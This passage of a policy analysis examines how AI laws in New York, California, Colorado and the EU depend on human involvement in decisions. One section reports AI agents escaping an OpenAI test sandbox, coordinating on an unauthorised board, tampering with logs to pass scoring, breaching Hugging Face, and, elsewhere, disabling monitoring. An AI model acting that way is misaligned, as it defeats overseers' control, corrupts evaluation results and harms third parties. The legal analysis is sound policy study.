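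A later count found more audits but not many more companies. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched periodically for over a year and collected 44 reports covering 116 audits published by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while more than 98% of them use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. This comparison overstates how many audits are missing, because much of that software stores and sorts applications without producing the kind of score the law covers.

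### An enforcer that seldom looked

New York's State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, between July 2023 and June 2025. The December 2025 audit report called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

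The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including some with the auditors' independence and methods. All 32 companies were on the list because researchers had found their published audits. The comparison therefore shows that the department missed potential problems among companies that had published audits, but not how many other companies should have published them.

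The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a way of finding violations without them, and it did not commit to fully investigating the 17 potential problems. Applicants rarely know enough to complain, so a department that waits for complaints will keep finding few violations. In the illustrative calculation above, the employer with 5,000 applicants needed its chance of paying the maximum fine to stay below about 6%. Under this kind of enforcement, the chance would almost certainly stay below that level.

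### Zero high-risk systems in California

A 2023 California law requires state agencies to report every "high-risk automated decision system" they use. The definition covers systems that "assist or replace" human discretion in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so agencies should have to report a system even if a person reviews its output.

The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) inventory reported no high-risk automated decision systems. The department asked 204 agencies, and 198 answered. CalMatters (2025), a news organisation, pointed out that the prison service assigned most inmates a score for their risk of reoffending. The state's employment department used fraud scores from Thomson Reuters in 2020 before pausing 1.1 million people's unemployment benefits. About 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. The state's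 chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, told CalMatters that agencies interpret the law for themselves and that his department knew only what they reported.

For the second inventory, the California Department of Technology asked more questions, checking each system that an agency reported and interviewing the agency about it. The department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six systems in use across three agencies, including prison risk scores, the Thomson Reuters fraud tool and software that flags students for cheating. One of the six, COMPAS, had been in use for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

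The first inventory had missed the prison service's other scoring tool, the California Static Risk Assessment, which predicts from a person's record whether they will be arrested for a felony within three years of release. People with the highest score cannot join two programmes that let prisoners serve time in the community. The prison service says it cannot change an automated score, so someone who thinks theirs is wrong has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal history.

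The legal definition was the same in both years, so its wording cannot explain the change from none to six. The technology department credits its more thorough checks, though the embarrassing press coverage may have helped too. A broad definition did not prevent omissions while agencies classified their own systems and nobody questioned their answers.

It is harder to establish whether agencies left systems out on purpose. The inventory mostly requires disclosure, so an agency had less to gain from leaving a system out than an employer has from avoiding an audit. Officials may not have thought that a spreadsheet of scores counted as "high-risk". But the employment department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the fraud tool, saying that this could help criminals. That concern may explain its silence, but it doesn't prove that the department knew the law required an answer.

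Questioning also led six agencies to remove seven entries from the second inventory after deciding that these did not meet the definition. The California Department of Technology agreed each time. Most of the withdrawals look right, since the seven include a cybersecurity tool and software for researching traffic. But one of the department's screening questions was whether an agency used an output for immediate decisions or as part of a more comprehensive review, a distinction the law does not make. A score that an official considers during a long review still assists the decision, and an agency could later use the question to relabel such a score as background.

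### How platforms label their decisions

Online platforms provide a much larger set of self-applied labels. When they remove or restrict content, the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to send a public database a statement that says whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or made by humans.

Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs analysed 156 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first two months, in late 2023. The platforms had detected and decided most cases automatically, but X, formerly Twitter, reported using no automation. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci compared 353 million statements from the first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found many inconsistencies, and X had the most.

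X may have chosen its label to avoid scrutiny, but the label could also be a reporting error or partly true. X reported far fewer decisions for its size than most of its rivals (TikTok made over 350 times as many per user), and people can handle a small number by hand. X also had little obvious motive to mislabel, because a platform must give users reasons however it makes its decisions. The studies show that labels on similar work vary between companies and can be unreliable, but they don't show why.

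### How California's privacy rules narrowed

Lobbying leaves better records than relabelling, because agencies usually publish the comments they receive. California's privacy rules are an example. The first draft, in December 2023, covered technology that made a decision or facilitated a human one. By the spring of 2024, the draft covered technology only if it would replace or "substantially facilitate" human decision-making. Supplying a key factor in a person's decision counted as substantial facilitation. Either draft would probably have covered the careful recruiter, who reads every file, as long as the ranking was a key factor.

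Formal consultation on California's rules for automated decision-making technology began in November 2024. *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that businesses argued the definition could cover almost any common software, including spreadsheets, and that Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution. In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency changed "substantially facilitate" to "substantially replace" in the definition, and its board adopted the rules that July. The rules no longer cover a recruiter who uses such software but carefully reviews its output before deciding.

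The agency's staff estimated that the changes would reduce businesses' first-year cost of complying with the automation rules from $834 million to $143 million. They also expected about 90% of the businesses originally covered to fall outside the rules. The new definition accounts for only part of these reductions, because the agency also stopped applying the rules to profiling for behavioural advertising. The estimates do not include losses to people who no longer receive a notice.

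The California Privacy Protection Agency gave its reasons in *FSOR Appendix B*, a table of comments and replies. It considers automation without human involvement a "higher-risk use" and chose to focus on that. It still rejected some of what businesses wanted. When one commenter argued that the agency could regulate only fully automated systems, it answered that state law does not limit it to those. It also refused to exempt software that searches applications for keywords, because an employer could use such software to make the decision with no human involved.

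Critics on the other side predicted that companies would add minimal human review to avoid the rules, and several said that businesses had already avoided Local Law 144 this way. They asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The agency replied that its rule already does, because a person cannot analyse an output without spending the necessary time on it. This interpretation brings the rule closer to Colorado's, which expressly mentions time.

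It also wrote that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage". That is legally correct, since a false claim of human review would break the rules. But the employer still makes the first judgment about whether it is covered, as California's own agencies did with the inventory until someone interviewed them.

Businesses openly asked for a narrower definition and largely got one, so this history shows intent in one sense. It does not show bad faith, because the agency heard the objections, published its answers and chose whom to protect. Applicants whose files the careful recruiter reads fall into a gap that the agency left deliberately.

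### The case against broad definitions

A broad definition creates burdens even when everyone is honest. Employers have to classify more software, people get more notices than they can read, and regulators have less time for each dangerous system. In September, before objecting to Colorado's presumption of influence, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce argued in *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (2026) that the proposed rules could cover scheduling and attendance software, and that small businesses might give up useful tools or leave the state. Banks and insurers would also have to repeat notices that federal law already requires.

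The comment gives no figures, but the concern about small businesses is reasonable. In the illustrative table, compliance costs $151 per applicant for the employer with 200 applicants and $1.60 for the one with 50,000. Some of Crenshaw's other requests would open new gaps. In the letter, Crenshaw asks Colorado to confirm that summarising tools don't trigger the act where a human "retains full decision authority", even if the decision-maker refers to the summary. Formal authority would then be enough to keep such a tool outside the act, whether or not the person exercised that authority.

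A narrower definition can also encourage employers to rely less on scores, and Wright and colleagues accept that New York's rule may do this. They would still prefer a law that covers any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. Their proposal would remove most of the room for argument about whether the law applies, but it would also cover employers who barely look at the score.

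Opponents of broad laws can point to Colorado, which repealed its first AI act before it took effect. The act, signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision, and a factor could qualify if it assisted the decision and was capable of changing the outcome. Developers and deployers would have had a duty of care to protect people from discrimination, and deployers would also have had to carry out yearly impact assessments and run a risk management programme. Critics called these requirements unworkable. xAI sued in April 2026, and the federal government moved to join the case, its first such step against a state AI law. On 14 May the governor signed the replacement.

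The repeal is weaker evidence against broad definitions than it first appears. Levi and Ghaemmaghami say the new act drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk management programme. But legislators kept a definition that covers software which only assists a human, and widened it in one respect by no longer requiring that the software be AI. The Trump administration's main objection was not to the broad definition but to rules on algorithmic discrimination, which it said made developers take account of race and sex. The episode suggests a broad definition is easier to defend when the duties attached to it are light. Because the 2024 act never took effect, nobody knows whether companies could have complied with it.

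### Older laws that reach the vendor

Two American court cases use laws written long before modern AI, and neither law depends on how much a human contributed to a decision. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's software and says they all rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination. Workday answered that it supplies software and its customers do the hiring.

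In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in northern California, allowed the main claims to proceed. Federal discrimination law covers an employer's "agents", and Lin held that Workday could be one if employers had delegated screening to it. On the facts Mobley alleged, the software did more than apply employers' criteria mechanically, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an employment agency.

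In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its software was involved in 1.1 billion rejected applications during the period in question. Workday can ask the court to reconsider the approval once there is more evidence, and neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. But the agency theory has already allowed a claim against a vendor to proceed, which Local Law 144 cannot do because it places duties on employers and not on their vendors.

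The other case is about what applicants may see. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, whose software rates applicants' fit for a job from zero to five. They argue that these ratings are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a federal law best known for credit files. The law also covers information about a person's character or personal characteristics that a company assembles and sells for use in hiring. If a court agrees, an employer would need an applicant's permission to obtain the rating and would have to provide a copy before rejecting anyone because of it. Applicants could also dispute mistakes.

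Eightfold denies the claims, and the argument is largely untested for AI ratings. The federal consumer finance regulator took a similar view of hiring scores in guidance it issued in October 2024 and withdrew in May 2025. Eightfold can argue that it only processes data for employers and doesn't assemble reports of its own.

Buying a ranking from a vendor can make it unclear who made the decision, but the vendor's involvement could also give applicants rights under the 1970 act, because an employer that ranks applicants with its own software and data is not buying a report from anyone. Neither case fills the whole gap. An applicant has to suspect the software before suing over it, and discrimination law does not help someone whom a tool rejected for a foolish but lawful reason.

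### Intent and absence

Much of the evidence of avoidance is a missing record, such as an audit or an inventory entry. Some of these records, perhaps a large part, are missing because the organisation really doesn't use a covered tool. Many employers have no ranking tool, and many more use one only as a minor aid. There is no reliable figure for how many employers use a tool that Local Law 144 covers, so nobody can calculate what share of them published no audit.

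Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for small employers, which seldom have lawyers watching city rules, than for the large companies that Gerchick and colleagues counted. It may also explain part of California's first inventory. Weak enforcement lets organisations avoid a law for other reasons without being punished, though it is not itself a reason to avoid one. If no one will ask, an employer that is unsure whether the law covers its tool has little reason to find out.

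Evidence of intent has to show that an organisation knew a duty might apply and acted to escape it. Accounts of clients who paid for audits and kept them private come closest to showing this, but the auditors who gave them spoke anonymously and named no company. The employer that stopped using its tools in New York also acted because of the law, but it complied by giving up the regulated activity. Business comments on draft rules show what companies wanted, but not that any of them misdescribed a system. The 23 employers that said the law did not apply could belong in any of these groups, and sorting them would require an inspector with access to their hiring records.

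## Where frontier AI laws depend on the human share

Laws on hiring tools and similar systems deal with harm to one person at a time, usually a lost job, loan or flat. Newer laws cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and disasters that could kill dozens of people. These laws seldom use the word "decision". But in California and New York, part of the law's scope depends on whether a model acted without meaningful human oversight, a condition close to the one in Article 22 of the GDPR. A token supervisor might therefore take a dangerous model outside part of a safety law, much as a token reviewer can take a hiring tool outside Article 22. The EU's rules for the same models depend much less on human involvement.

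### What California and New York count as a catastrophe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk".

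A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (the weapons clause)
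- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" (the autonomy clause)
- evading the control of its developer or user (the evasion clause)

Only the autonomy clause mentions human oversight, and the act does not define "meaningful". The tests of human review for decisions about individuals do not automatically apply. California's privacy rules, for example, define human involvement only for their own purposes. The clause is most naturally read as excluding conduct that has meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, any one of which is sufficient. Having someone watch an agent and be able to stop it might therefore be enough, though it would not be under Article 22.

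The clause also doesn't specify whose oversight counts. Suppose a skilled criminal directs a model through a cyberattack, checking each step and correcting its mistakes. This is meaningful supervision in the ordinary sense, so the clause seems not to apply, though it might if the criminal started the attack and then left the model unsupervised. Yet the criminal's supervision makes things worse for the victim, unlike that of a careful human reviewer, who gives a job applicant some protection. A court could still apply the clause by reading "oversight" as restraint by someone responsible, and the act calls for a liberal reading that serves its purposes.

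The list of crimes raises another problem, because murder and theft depend partly on what the person was thinking. SB 53 applies if the model's conduct would have been one of the listed crimes had a human committed it, which avoids the question of whether a model can intend anything. But a human who cuts the power to a hospital may have committed murder or may have pressed the wrong switch by mistake, and the clause doesn't specify which state of mind to assume. Cyberattacks are simpler, because the clause covers them whether or not they would be a crime.

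The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, repeats the three clauses almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has occurred. Repeat violations will carry penalties of up to $3 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), a new office in the state's financial regulator will have power to make rules, so it could perhaps explain what "meaningful" requires. California's emergency office has no such general power, and SB 53 requires a yearly review only of the definitions that determine which models and developers count as "frontier".

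The earlier version of New York's RAISE Act was broader. A reportable "safety incident" could include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" (quoted in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*) if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. A spokesman for the bill's Senate sponsor told the San Francisco Public Press, for *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, that the event could be reportable before it caused any harm. The amendment replaced this definition with California's list.

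Congress could displace both acts. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to override state AI laws while imposing a duty of care on AI companies. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

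### The EU's wider definitions

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most capable models, can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their foreseeable effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition has no condition about human oversight.

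Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate and secure them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" covers harm that a person causes by acting on the system's output, as when a doctor gives a wrong dose that the software recommended.

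A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This description depends on what people are able to do, so having a supervisor present does not help the developer if that supervisor could not stop the model.

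The EU's broad approach has drawbacks. Almost any accident could qualify if the person responsible had consulted a chatbot first, and a developer will often never learn what someone did with its model's advice. The American approach is easier to defend than the odd case of the careful criminal suggests, because a person who chooses to commit a crime can already be prosecuted, and a state with a small emergency office may prefer to hear only about dangers that existing criminal law handles badly.

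### Three versions of one attack

Suppose a cyberattack destroys $2 billion of data and equipment at a group of hospitals, but nobody is hurt. In one version, a user asks a model to check a network for faults, and it attacks the hospitals without being told to. In another, the model asks the user to approve each step, and the user clicks "yes" every time without understanding the steps. In a third, the model only explains how to carry out the attack, and a person does it.

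| Version | Autonomy clause | Other clauses of SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts alone | Applies | Evasion clause probably applies too | Serious incident; cyber offence and perhaps loss of control |
| Person approves every step blindly | Should apply, but "meaningful" is undefined | Evasion clause applies if the model misled the person | Serious incident; cyber offence |
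| Model advises and a person attacks | Does not apply | None apply to a cyberattack | Serious incident if the advice led to the harm; cyber offence |

The blind approver is the nominal supervisor described in earlier sections. A court would probably borrow the idea that a merely symbolic review doesn't count. But the developer's only record may be a log of several hundred approvals, which looks like close supervision. Anthropic's test of its coding agent showed that approvals are weak evidence that anyone understood what they were approving.

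If the model described its steps misleadingly, the evasion clause should apply regardless of what the user clicked, because the model escaped the user's control by deceiving them. If it accurately described every step to someone who couldn't follow, that is hard to call evasion, and the result depends entirely on what "meaningful" requires. A nominal supervisor is therefore most likely to change the classification when the model describes its steps accurately but the supervisor is careless.

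The gap is wider when a model advises a person. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature named AI-enabled hacking by malicious users among the catastrophes it feared. But the act's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert assistance only for weapons. A model that could talk someone through releasing a pathogen therefore poses a catastrophic risk under the act, while one that could talk them through a $2 billion cyberattack doesn't, at least on the ground of expert assistance. Adding a human supervisor doesn't change how the act treats weapons advice, because the weapons clause has no condition about human oversight.

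The American definitions also exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so they add little to the rules on systems that propose military targets, even those that include a frontier model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally prevent hacking switched off. According to OpenAI's account, reported in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had told the models to hack within the test, but not to leave it or attack another company.

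Two employees of the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). They found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it, partly by trying to tamper with logs.

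Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI did not notice it until well afterwards, as Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports, citing Reuters. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

The break-in seems to meet the autonomy clause's condition about human oversight. OpenAI's staff designed and started the test, but that does not mean they supervised conduct that was never part of the task. When Alabama opened an investigation in August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) alleged a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". OpenAI could reply that it had controls but they failed. On a very literal reading, it could even argue that humans did intervene, since Hugging Face's staff shut the attack down.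 Counting the victim's self-defence as human intervention would be absurd, but the clause does not rule it out.

The break-in fell below the threshold because it did too little damage. Nobody died, and no published account puts the loss near $1 billion. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require actual harm. One requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the other two, loss of control and tampering with or theft of a model's weights (its learned parameters), require death or bodily injury. A better test of meaningful oversight would not have made any of these three apply.

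The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad. The exclusion appears in only one of the four definitions, and it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer to defeat its controls. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, and nothing in its account suggests it was testing whether agents would tamper with its logs.

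It is less clear whether the rest of the definition fits. Escaping through a software flaw defeats a control without necessarily deceiving anyone, and software that grades a test isn't obviously "monitoring". Tampering with logs fits better, provided OpenAI used those logs to monitor the agents. On catastrophic risk, the agents carried out a real attack on another company while nobody was watching them, which is fairly good evidence that the models could do what the autonomy clause describes. OpenAI could respond that copying five datasets is far less serious than a billion-dollar disaster, and that its customers never get models with the filters off.

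Even if the definition did apply, the public would not have learned of the incident through SB 53, because the report would have gone to the emergency office in confidence and been exempt from the state's public records law. New York's act was not yet in force, but its earlier wording would probably have required a report, because the agents did something that no user had asked for and showed that they could do something worse.

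The EU's definitions also leave some doubt about whether the break-in counts as a reportable incident. It caused no death or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, but it could have breached data protection duties if the five datasets contained personal data. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, covers the break-in more clearly because it calls on signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI could still argue that part of the incident fell outside the AI Act, which generally excludes research and testing on models before they reach the market, although the attack also involved at least one released model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

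### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's two grounds are its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. Neither ground depends on how much a human contributed or has a threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion. SB 53 allows claims on these grounds because its duties add to those in other laws.

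Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but told investigators about more than 80. If that is right, the state learned of most of these incidents because it investigated, not because a frontier AI law required OpenAI to report them.

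OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The AP article, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), also lists OpenAI's response, including stronger safeguards and published technical reports. Pusateri's objection has some merit. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that have publicly disclosed such escapes, according to KQED, and a company that discloses more gives prosecutors more evidence to use.

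The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. The court orders may still matter more than the money.

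No court has ruled on these claims, and there is no known ruling on what SB 53's definitions mean. In February, a watchdog group did accuse OpenAI of breaking the act over a different model, but OpenAI denied it, according to the headline of Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026).

### Models inside the developer's own company

SB 53 covers a developer's internal use of its models. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and of these only deployment means giving the model to somebody else. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. It may choose another reasonable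 schedule without the office's approval, whereas in New York the regulator has to agree to the change.

These duties matter for the July incident because they do not depend on anyone getting hurt. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework breaks SB 53 even if no critical safety incident occurs. But the developer writes the framework, so a vague one is easier to comply with. The developer must publish a report on a model's risks only when it deploys the model, so the law does not require a report for a model that never leaves the company.

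According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations designed to make models deceive someone would not apply here. Even so, the ability to disable monitoring is not an incident under the act, because the definition covers a model that uses deceptive techniques. The ability should appear in the developer's assessment of its internal risks, which only the emergency office will see.

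A developer could also name employees as supervisors of its internal agents and treat the autonomy clause as irrelevant to those agents. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in the attack. Spending ten seconds on each would have taken a person about 47 hours of an intrusion that lasted roughly two and a half days. Nobody can meaningfully approve actions one by one at that pace. A supervisor of many agents needs working alarms, limits on what the agents can reach and a reliable way to stop them. If the company lacks these, the supervisor's job title should not affect its risk assessment, and the evasion clause would still apply to an agent that slipped out of control.

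The EU's position on internal use is less clear. The AI Act's preamble treats a model as not on the market if the developer uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Agents that write the code for a company's next commercial model may or may not be essential to a service. But the duty to assess systemic risks covers risks from a model's development, so a developer that already sells the model must also consider what the model does in the laboratory.

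*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a study of how California should carry out SB 53, argues that the state needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It describes the act as a first step that lets companies design their own safety practices while the government checks the evidence. The July break-in shows why checking the evidence is difficult, since the act gave the state no clear right to a report on the most prominent case so far.

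### One model under both kinds of law

A frontier developer can be subject to both safety laws and laws on consumer decisions for the same model. Suppose it uses its newest model to sort 200 job applicants while an employee watches a dashboard with a stop button but opens no files. The safety laws treat this as internal use, but unfairly rejecting 190 applicants is not a catastrophe under them. From January, California's privacy rules should treat the rejections as automated decisions because the employee analysed nothing about the applicants, but under SB 53 the same employee might well count as supervising the model.

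The company could therefore accurately describe the hiring process as supervised in a safety assessment and as automated in a notice to applicants. This is a problem only if one description is used in place of the other, for example if the company uses its safety paperwork to persuade a privacy regulator that a human was involved in each decision. SB 53's duties are cumulative with those under other laws, so complying with it is no defence to a breach of privacy law.

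Documents written for one kind of law can still help under the other. SB 53 requires developers to publish each new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Colorado's chatbot exclusion and the EU's intended-purpose test both depend partly on what a developer publishes. A developer that lists "screening job applications" as an intended use in its safety report would therefore find it hard to deny that purpose under either law.

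The American frontier AI laws do not cover unfair rejections, even on a very large scale. If a widely used model wrongly rejected two million job applicants, each might have a small claim under a consumer or discrimination law. SB 53 wouldn't apply, because rejecting an applicant isn't on its list of conduct and a lost job is not obviously damage to property. The EU's definition of a serious incident can cover this case, even when a recruiter acted on the model's advice, because it includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. But discrimination is not one of the four risks that the code of practice always requires developers to assess, so a developer has to identify that risk for itself.

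## Drafting rules that leave fewer gaps

Legislators could close many of these gaps with better wording, but broader wording also covers software that nobody needs to regulate. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists six requirements for a legal definition: it should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to survive technical change. Schuett judges "too much" and "too little" by the law's objective, so a word such as "solely" can suit one law and leave a gap in another.

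A practicable definition is one people can apply easily, using information they normally have. Tests of human involvement do badly by this standard, because a rejected applicant knows what job they applied for but not whether anyone opened their file.

Drafters also have to expect organisations to look for ways around the rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studies "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. For example, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to make similar crops that the rules did not cover. The paper found little documented avoision of the AI Act so far, so most of its examples for that law are predictions.

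### Influence instead of replacement

A law could apply "if software materially influenced the outcome, whether or not a person made the final decision". This would cover advisory outputs, including a ranking that a recruiter can see while carefully reading every file.

The word "materially" is hard to define. The law could define it by whether a different AI output could have changed the result for this person. In the earlier example, an employer adds up to 30 points from an AI to up to 70 from human assessors and hires anyone who reaches 70. A candidate with 35 human points fails with any AI score, so the AI had no influence. For anyone with 40 to 69 human points, the result depends on the AI score. This test is more precise than comparing the weights of the two scores, and it excludes people whose result the AI could not have changed.

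It doesn't help much when a recruiter forms an overall impression, because there is no calculation to redo. It also makes organisations spend time examining many tools that turn out not to matter.

Companies can try to move the threshold. Yew and colleagues report that Workday, which Derek Mobley is suing, has proposed policies limited to AI that is a "controlling" factor in a decision. A company could also add a fixed rule after the AI, such as a script that rejects everyone the model marked "weak", and claim that the script made the decision. A law that refers to "software" instead of "AI" avoids that argument.

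### Human review as a duty

A law could state that "a person's review or approval does not take a system outside this law", so that organisations can't avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer. The European Commission already reads the AI Act's high-risk list this way in its draft guidelines. Yew and colleagues want the EU to go further and clarify that a human "veneer" doesn't stop software from being an AI system. They think a firm could argue that software which only advises people has no real autonomy. The argument looks weak, because the Act's definition includes recommendations, but adding a sentence to rule it out would do no harm.

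The drawback of this technique is that an employer gains less from paying for a good reviewer. A law could restore some of the incentive by reducing the employer's duties while keeping the system in scope. For instance, if tests with planted errors show that reviewers catch most mistakes, the law could require an outside audit every three years instead of every year, while still requiring notice to applicants.

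An employer can also meet a duty to review with a poor review. Colorado's August draft tried to prevent this by requiring that the reviewer not be a subordinate of the original decision-maker and be protected from retaliation. Crenshaw objected that small businesses may have nobody else to do the review, which is a fair point about a firm of five people but not about one of five hundred. The draft also treated a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. Crenshaw rightly replied that this casts doubt on every reviewer who confirms a decision, which is also why override rates mislead.

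### Making the organisation prove its case

Because the organisation holds the records, a law could provide that "if an output about a person was available to the decision-maker, the organisation must show that it made no material difference". This rule resembles Colorado's presumption but omits the August drafts' condition that the output be consistent with the outcome.

Tax law offers some evidence that the burden of proof matters. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities cancel the benefit of an artificial arrangement even if it complies with every specific rule. *The general anti-avoidance rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2024) compares companies in countries that adopted or strengthened such rules with companies elsewhere. Tax avoidance fell significantly after the change, and the effect was strongest in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof.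 Hiring differs greatly from corporate tax, but in both cases the regulated company holds the records.

The main burden is keeping those records. As Crenshaw warns, detailed notes on each human review could expose businesses in later lawsuits, but they would also help a business that had reviewed cases properly. Businesses trying to evade the rule would probably manufacture evidence, for example by having recruiters tick a box marked "independent view formed" after seeing the score. Software can make this harder by hiding the score until the recruiter has entered a view.

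### Joint outcomes and named organisations

An agent can reject 190 people through steps that each look clerical. A suitable clause might read "steps and systems that contribute to one outcome count together, whoever runs them and whenever they run". Without the final phrase, an employer could avoid the rule by buying the summariser and the sorter from different companies, or by waiting a month between sorting and rejection.

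A drafter could exclude tools such as file converters and calendars by adding the limit suggested earlier for the EU draft, that a component counts only if it can change the next component's conclusion. Someone would still have to trace the chain of components, which takes a lot of work when an agent chooses its own tools.

Counting the steps together leaves open who owes the applicant an answer. A law could say that "the organisation in whose name an outcome takes effect is responsible for it to the person affected". Applicants would then know whom to ask, and the vendor and the employer could no longer each say the other was responsible. But a small employer would become responsible for software it cannot inspect, so the clause needs a matching duty on suppliers. The Colorado Attorney General asked in August whether vendors should have to help employers respond to requests for data and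 corrections.

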